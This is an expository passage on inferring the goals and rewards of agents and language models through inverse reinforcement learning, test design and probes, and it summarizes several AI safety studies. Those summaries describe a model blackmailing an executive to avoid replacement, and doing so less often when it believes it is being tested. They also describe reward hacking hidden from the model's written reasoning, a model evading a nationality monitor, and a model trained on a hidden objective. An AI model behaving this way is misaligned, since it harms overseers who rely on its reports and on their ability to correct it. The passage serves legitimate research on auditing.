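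3. Adjust α for each situation separately, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is nearly indifferent. If the best situation is worth 1 and the worst 0, the situation is worth 1 − α.

The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 situations and an error of 0.01, 27 environments are enough, with 20 for the two tournaments and seven for the gambles.

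A single wrong record can send the search in the wrong direction, but repetition solves this too. The procedure makes about 9,000 comparisons, and if one record in ten is wrong at random, recording each choice 23 times gets all of them right with more than 99 percent probability. Randomness in the agent's own choices is harder to handle. As α approaches the right value, the two options become almost equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses nearly at random in the comparisons that would make the estimate most precise.

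Few observers have this much control. Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square is worth 10 to the agent, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With a single maze, the best of the standard methods they tried still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. A series of mazes can show, for instance, that the agent prefers a smaller reward four steps away to a larger one eleven steps away, which limits how much larger the second reward can be. Amin and Singh prove that always picking the maze that guarantees the largest reduction in the remaining possibilities takes only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible plan.

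In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the observer keeps the environment fixed and adds a known reward to the agent's unknown one. In each situation, the agent can stay or move to a reference situation, and the observer varies the added reward for staying to find the level at which the agent switches. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven rounds are enough to determine all of them to within 0.01, regardless of how many situations there are.

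If someone else picks the tasks, this guarantee no longer holds, since the same uninformative task might keep coming up. Suppose the learner proposes a policy for each task, and a person demonstrates the right one whenever the proposal is worse by more than ε. Amin and colleagues give a method that needs at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) corrections, whatever the tasks are. The learner may never learn the whole reward function, but it still eventually stops making mistakes larger than ε on the tasks it is given.

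Whatever environments the observer chooses, the reward's zero point and units remain undetermined, although a known payment can fix the units if the agent values it as the observer assumes. A constant reward also still fits any behavior. These ambiguities matter little for prediction. The more serious problem is that both procedures assume the agent plans perfectly and understands each new environment. If the observer doesn't know how the agent plans, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies no matter how many environments the observer tests.

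### Tests the observer cannot run

An observer can't stage every input. They can't give a system real control over a power grid to see what it does, and a simulation is a fair substitute only if the system treats it the same way. Some features may also be impossible to separate. If a sign-off and a verified identity always appear together, the observer can only add or remove both at once. Under a parity rule, doing so changes the answer when exactly one of them is on the list, but it doesn't show which one. The gap is harmless until the company changes its procedures and one feature starts to appear without the other.

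Errors can also be concentrated on the requests used as tests. Suppose the judge misreads every request that has only one feature. With 100 features, there are 100 such requests among about 10³⁰, so the overall error rate is practically zero. But every single-feature test gives the wrong answer, and an observer who repeats these tests will infer a list of exactly the features that aren't on the real one. Comparing pairs of random requests avoids this problem, because those requests almost never have just one feature. It doesn't help when the error depends on a particular feature. If the judge reverses its reading whenever feature 5 is present, every comparison will make feature 5 look as if it is on the list when it isn't, and off the list when it is.

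A system that recognizes tests causes the same problem even when the judge makes no errors. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it was about to be replaced and had the means to blackmail the executive responsible. They asked it to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and a model's stated belief may not be what drives its choice, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of recognizing a test. But an observer who had only the runs in which the model said it was being tested would have estimated a blackmail rate about an eighth of the rate in the runs in which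 it said the situation was real.

More tests would only measure more precisely what the system does when it believes it is being tested, so they would not correct such an estimate. A partial remedy is to build each test by changing one feature of a real logged request. This suits the comparison method, which never needs a request that looks unusual on its own, but a system with memory might notice a series of near-duplicates.

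Finding a parity list in a noisy passive log may be infeasible, but testing a proposed list against the log is easy. At η = 0.1, 30 ordinary entries are enough to distinguish the right list from a wrong one with less than a 1 percent chance of error either way. An observer can therefore use chosen tests to find a rule and passive records to check whether the system also follows it when nobody is testing. This check covers only situations that are common in the log. If the system departs from the rule in one request in 10,000, a sample of 30 entries will almost certainly not include a departure.

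## Measurements on language models

Researchers who study language models can choose and repeat their prompts. With some models, they can also read the activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. They often know the intended goal because they trained the model to pursue it or stated it in the prompt, so they can compare it with the goal they infer.

### Recovering a known reward

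Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to recover a goal that they had trained into models themselves. They trained several small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then gave the same prompts to each trained model (the "expert") and to the version from before this training (the "baseline"), and collected a continuation of about 20 tokens from each. The observer has to infer the reward from these pairs:

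1. The program turns each completion o into a list of numbers φ(o), its features, taken from the language model's own representation of the text.
2. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(o) = θ · φ(o), with unknown weights θ.
3. It treats each pair as a choice of the expert's completion o⁺ over the baseline's completion o⁻. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options, this choice has probability 1/(1 + exp(−α(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)))), where α is a constant.
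4. It starts with a prior distribution, in which every weight is centered on zero with the same spread, and applies Bayes' rule to the pairs. The result, called the posterior, shows how plausible each set of weights is given the data. Since the exact posterior has no simple formula, the program approximates it with a separate normal distribution for each weight.

The main source of noise here is random sampling. The baseline sometimes writes a cleaner continuation than the expert, so that pair ranks the two in the wrong order. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such reversals, and it would fit this experiment exactly if training had worked perfectly. This kind of training rewards a model but penalizes it for drifting from the baseline. Perfect training would multiply the baseline's probability of each completion o by exp(R(o)/λ), up to a normalizing constant, where λ is the strength of the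 penalty. For a pair in random order, the odds that o₁ rather than o₂ came from the expert would then be exp((R(o₁) − R(o₂))/λ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with α = 1/λ.

The method therefore had favorable conditions, since an auditor who has only the finished model cannot form such pairs. Even with both versions, the pairs reveal only what training changed, not the aims that the two versions share.

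Bou and colleagues also ran the method on models trained to be helpful. The table shows how well the inferred rewards performed on two models from Meta, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters:

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: pairs in which the expert's text scores higher | 75% | 77% |
| Toxicity: chance that a non-toxic text outscores a toxic one | 83% | 92% |
| Helpfulness: pairs in which the expert's text scores higher | 73% | 73% |

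Even on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the baseline models produced it only about 12 to 26 percent of the time. In many pairs, both completions were therefore harmless and the reward had little to distinguish, so the 75 percent doesn't mean that the inferred reward is wrong a quarter of the time.

To test the inferred reward in practice, Bou and colleagues used it to train the baseline again. They had split the pairs into five rounds and updated the posterior after each one. Rewards from the later rounds all reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did, but with the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And".

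### What a narrower posterior shows

Bou and colleagues measure the width of the posterior by its log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. They take a falling value as evidence that the reward is becoming better identified. For Llama-3.2-1B, they compared a single round with the five-round procedure:

| | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
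| Pairs in which the expert's text scores higher | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Chance that a non-toxic text outscores a toxic one | 80% | 83% |

The drop in the log-determinant from −196 to −897 is spread over many weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so the standard deviation of a typical weight fell by only about 16 percent. The larger model has a lower log-determinant, −1,285, but it also has twice as many weights, and its posterior is wider per weight than Llama-3.2-1B's.

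Dividing the data into rounds adds no information. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the program processes the pairs all at once or in five batches, so any extra narrowing must come from additional pairs or from the approximation.

The approximation can also hide the ambiguity that the posterior is supposed to reveal. Suppose two features, such as a verified identity and a sign-off, always appear together. The data determine the sum of their weights but not how it divides between them. In the exact posterior, the standard deviation of each weight never falls below about 70 percent of its starting value, however many pairs the observer collects. But separate normal distributions can't represent a known sum with an unknown difference, and the best approximation of this kind gives each weight a standard deviation that shrinks toward zero. Features taken from a language model's representation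 of text are often correlated, so this could easily happen in practice.

Even an exact posterior narrows around the best answer that the assumed features allow, which may be wrong. Suppose training penalized insults, but the features recorded only swearing. Because insults often contain swear words, the posterior would increasingly concentrate on an aversion to swearing. An auditor who trusted it would expect the model to be indifferent to a politely worded insult.

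Bou and colleagues check for inputs on which the inferred reward is unreliable. They found a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's variance and a text's distance from the training data. This is largely because the variance is calculated by multiplying each weight's variance by the square of its feature and adding the results, so a text with extreme features is bound to have a large variance. The variance can therefore flag unusual text, but it cannot show whether the reward is right for ordinary text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance was higher for a completion from a prompt with keywords than for one from a clean prompt about 87 percent of the time. The toxicity score did little better than chance at the same comparison.

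The retraining test is better evidence than the narrowing because it could have failed, and it did fail with the first-round reward. The test shows that the later rewards were good enough to reduce toxicity in these models, but they may still differ from the original reward elsewhere, since many reward functions lead to the same behavior. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of fixed features may be too simple for complex behavior, and that they used small to mid-sized models and a classifier in place of human judgments.

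### Separating goals from mistakes in a grid world

When a model fails at a task, it may have misread the situation, had a different goal, or failed to act on information it had. Two studies tried to separate these possibilities by examining the model's activations along with its behavior. Both tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grids drawn as text. The researchers set the task and recorded every move accurately, so the noise came from the model, which sampled its moves at a temperature of 0.7.

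Arghal and colleagues compared a language model's moves through a grid with the shortest routes. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference, so the model was not simply favoring certain directions. In another test, two routes were equally short, but one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71 versus 76 percent).

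Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe, a small network that predicts the grid's layout from the language model's activations. The probe classified about 70 to 76 percent of squares correctly. They calculated the best moves on this decoded map and found that, on average, 57.9 percent of the model's mistakes on the real grid would have been correct moves on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

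That conclusion is plausible, but 57.9 percent overstates the evidence for it. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead toward the goal, so even a map unrelated to the model's beliefs would make some wrong moves look right. The probe's mistakes also add recording noise to the decoded map. Overall, the real grid accounted for 87 percent of the model's moves and the decoded map for 83 percent. When the researchers considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

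In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues added inverse reinforcement learning to this approach. They recorded 3,194 decisions in 200 runs of a task in which a model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in one fixed 9 × 9 grid. They assumed that the value g of a situation is a weighted sum of activation features and that the model chooses among the four neighboring situations by the Boltzmann formula. They fitted the weights twice, once to moves the model made after reasoning in writing and once to moves they forced it to make without reasoning.

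The fitted values predicted 45 percent of the held-out moves the model made after reasoning and 29 percent of those it made without reasoning. Random guessing would predict 25 percent. Even partway through its reasoning, the model's preferred move was optimal for the assigned task 77 percent of the time. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, because several moves can be optimal at once. Still, an observer who assumed that the model's goal was the assigned task would probably have predicted its moves better than one who relied on the fitted values.

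Okcu and colleagues then used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They define the belief–action gap as

max over a′ of E[g(next situation after a′)] − E[g(next situation after the chosen action)],

where E averages over the situations the model might believe it is in. The gap is zero if the model takes the best action given its beliefs.

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
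|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Value of knowing the true situation | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.49 | 2.09 |

After reasoning, the model's moves matched its decoded beliefs and values better, although the beliefs were less precise. This suggests that reasoning helps the model act on information it already has. But because the researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, part of the improved match could come from a change in the fitted values.

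Direct questions gave similar results. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked by a wall and chose it anyway. The researchers also interrupted the model during its reasoning to see which move it favored. The favored move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers about the grid changed along with it only 14 times. An observer who explains every bad move by a false belief or an odd goal would therefore misread some of this model's behavior. But the probes show only that information is present in the activations, and the researchers were mostly unable to steer the model's moves by editing those activations.

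### When the wording changes the answer

Repeating a prompt averages out sampling randomness but not the effect of the prompt's wording. Okcu and colleagues measured a version of this effect by adding a sentence to a model's unfinished reasoning. A neutral sentence changed the model's favored move in 9.6 percent of cases. A sentence claiming that the second-best move was correct changed it in every case where the model gave its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases where that probability was at least 0.95.

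The way options are presented also affects what an agent chooses. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe an earlier experiment in which they altered shopping websites while AI agents used them. The agents responded far more strongly than people do to changes in prices, ratings and nudges. An observer who saw only one version of a website would have mistaken part of this response for a stable preference.

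Repeating the same prompt does not reduce the error that comes from its wording. Suppose a system approves about half of some kind of request, but the rate varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An observer who sends one wording 1,000 times will estimate the overall rate with a standard error of about 10 points. Sending 100 wordings ten times each reduces the standard error to about 2 points with the same number of answers.

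Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, built some of this variation into their design. They gave models short stories in which someone has baked a cake, for example, and an expert privately rates it from one to five stars. The model chose what the expert would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The researchers assumed that the probability of each phrase is proportional to

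exp(α(ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression)),

where "impression" measures how well the phrase conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. They inferred the three weights ω, along with α, from the model's choices. They also asked each model separately what it took the phrases to mean, so that an unusual understanding of a word would not look like an unusual goal.

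Models that reasoned before answering put more weight on information than on kindness. Instructions to be informative, kind or both shifted the weights in the expected directions, and did so more strongly than similar instructions shift people's. The researchers shuffled the phrases and averaged over versions of the stories in the first, second and third person, which cancels some effects of wording but doesn't show how large they are. Because one sentence of instructions can change the weights so much, the weights describe what a model favors under a particular prompt and may differ under another.

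Prompt wording also affects language models used as judges, so an observer who uses a known error rate to correct a model's verdicts needs to have measured that rate with the same prompt.

### Searching for a hidden objective

All of these researchers knew which goals to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a goal without being told what it might be. They trained a language model on invented documents describing the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias in the documents was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the language model to exploit many of these biases, and it then exploited others that it had only seen described in the documents. The goal of getting high scores from reward models explains all of the model's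 quirks, including adding chocolate to savory recipes, which looks like a random mistake on its own.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data identified the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

Only one team was in this position, so the result is weak evidence about how much access matters in general, and it doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. But it does show a problem that doesn't arise with the approval log, which lists every feature in advance. A few requests for recipes would reveal the model's habit of adding chocolate, and repeating them would show that it wasn't chance. But an auditor has to think of asking for recipes, and then has to guess what adding chocolate has in common with the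 model's other habits.

### When training changes the record

Many observers rely on a model's written reasoning to learn why it acted as it did. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that show how training can make this reasoning less reliable as a record. The figures concern reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. They come from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which training put pressure on the reasoning itself.

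During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

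Suppose an observer counts a model's hacks by reading its reasoning, and corrects the count with the error rate measured at the start. If the model hacks 1,000 times at first, 888 of the hacks appear in the reasoning, and dividing by 0.888 recovers the true count. If the true count then rises by 26 percent to 1,260, but only 801 hacks appear in the reasoning, the same correction gives about 900. The observer therefore reports a 10 percent fall in hacking.

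The judge in the approval log made errors at a fixed rate, whatever the system did. Here, the error rate rose for the behavior the observer was looking for, because training discouraged the model from mentioning it. Checking the solutions showed that the apparent decline in hacking was false, because the model could stop mentioning a hack without removing the evidence from its code or answers.

### Establishing deceptive intent

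A model that hacks its tests without mentioning it may be hiding something, or it may have learned only that certain words lower its score. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why such cases are hard to classify. It focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. Testing a detector for this requires examples confidently labeled as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that researchers do not yet have enough of them.

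A dog might whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously skeptical, a learned habit is the more likely explanation. The same question arises for a language model that researchers trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language. It could have planned to evade the monitor, or training could have given it an unplanned habit of writing more critically about some people.

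Role-play adds another uncertainty. Researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario, and the model may treat the scenario as a request to play a character. If researchers label the resulting behavior as strategic deception, a detector that correctly ignores role-play will appear to miss cases.

The paper recommends making small changes to the situation, especially to what the other party believes, and checking whether the model adjusts. According to the paper, labels based on written reasoning are sound for the models of 2025 but may not be enough for later ones. The Gemini run shows how training could undermine such labels.

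### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. They mainly criticize a definition under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that its behavior matches what one would predict if it were pursuing that goal optimally. Their example is a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so under this definition wandering at random is indistinguishable from searching for cheese. They concede that technical fixes can handle such cases, such as first measuring what the agent is capable of and then measuring how much of that ability it uses.

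Rajcic and Søgaard consider other problems deeper. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each description can be made more specific without limit. If there are two mice, each one's behavior depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Examining a model's internals does not avoid the difficulty, because researchers have to decide which examples of goal-directed systems to train their probes on. They conclude that any such measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

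Cherep and colleagues are more optimistic about measuring behavior. They point out that two coding agents can pass the same tests even if one fixes the bug and the other writes special cases for the tests. They say a score fails to identify a property if two policies have the same score but differ in that property. A good behavioral test gives different results whenever the property differs. Skalse and colleagues use the same relation to compare sources of data, but they apply it to reward functions instead of policies. Cherep and colleagues want researchers to build such tests by systematically varying the environment, and they regard studying a model's internals as a complement.

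The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Cherep and colleagues define φ as a property of the policy, such as whether a coding agent's fix works on cases outside the tests. Two observers who run the same test on the same agent should get the same answer, apart from noise, and more tests reduce the noise. But a goal is not such a property, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same policy is compatible with every goal, given a suitable planner. To name a goal, the observers also have to agree on how the agent plans and which goals to consider.

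The result therefore depends on assumptions, but it isn't arbitrary. An observer can test whether the mouse wants cheese or just food by offering it bread. No experiment can test every possible description of a goal, but an observer doesn't need to test them all to predict what the mouse will do in a particular kitchen. In the studies of language models, an inferred goal was most convincing where it led to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, such as how a model would behave after training on the inferred reward.
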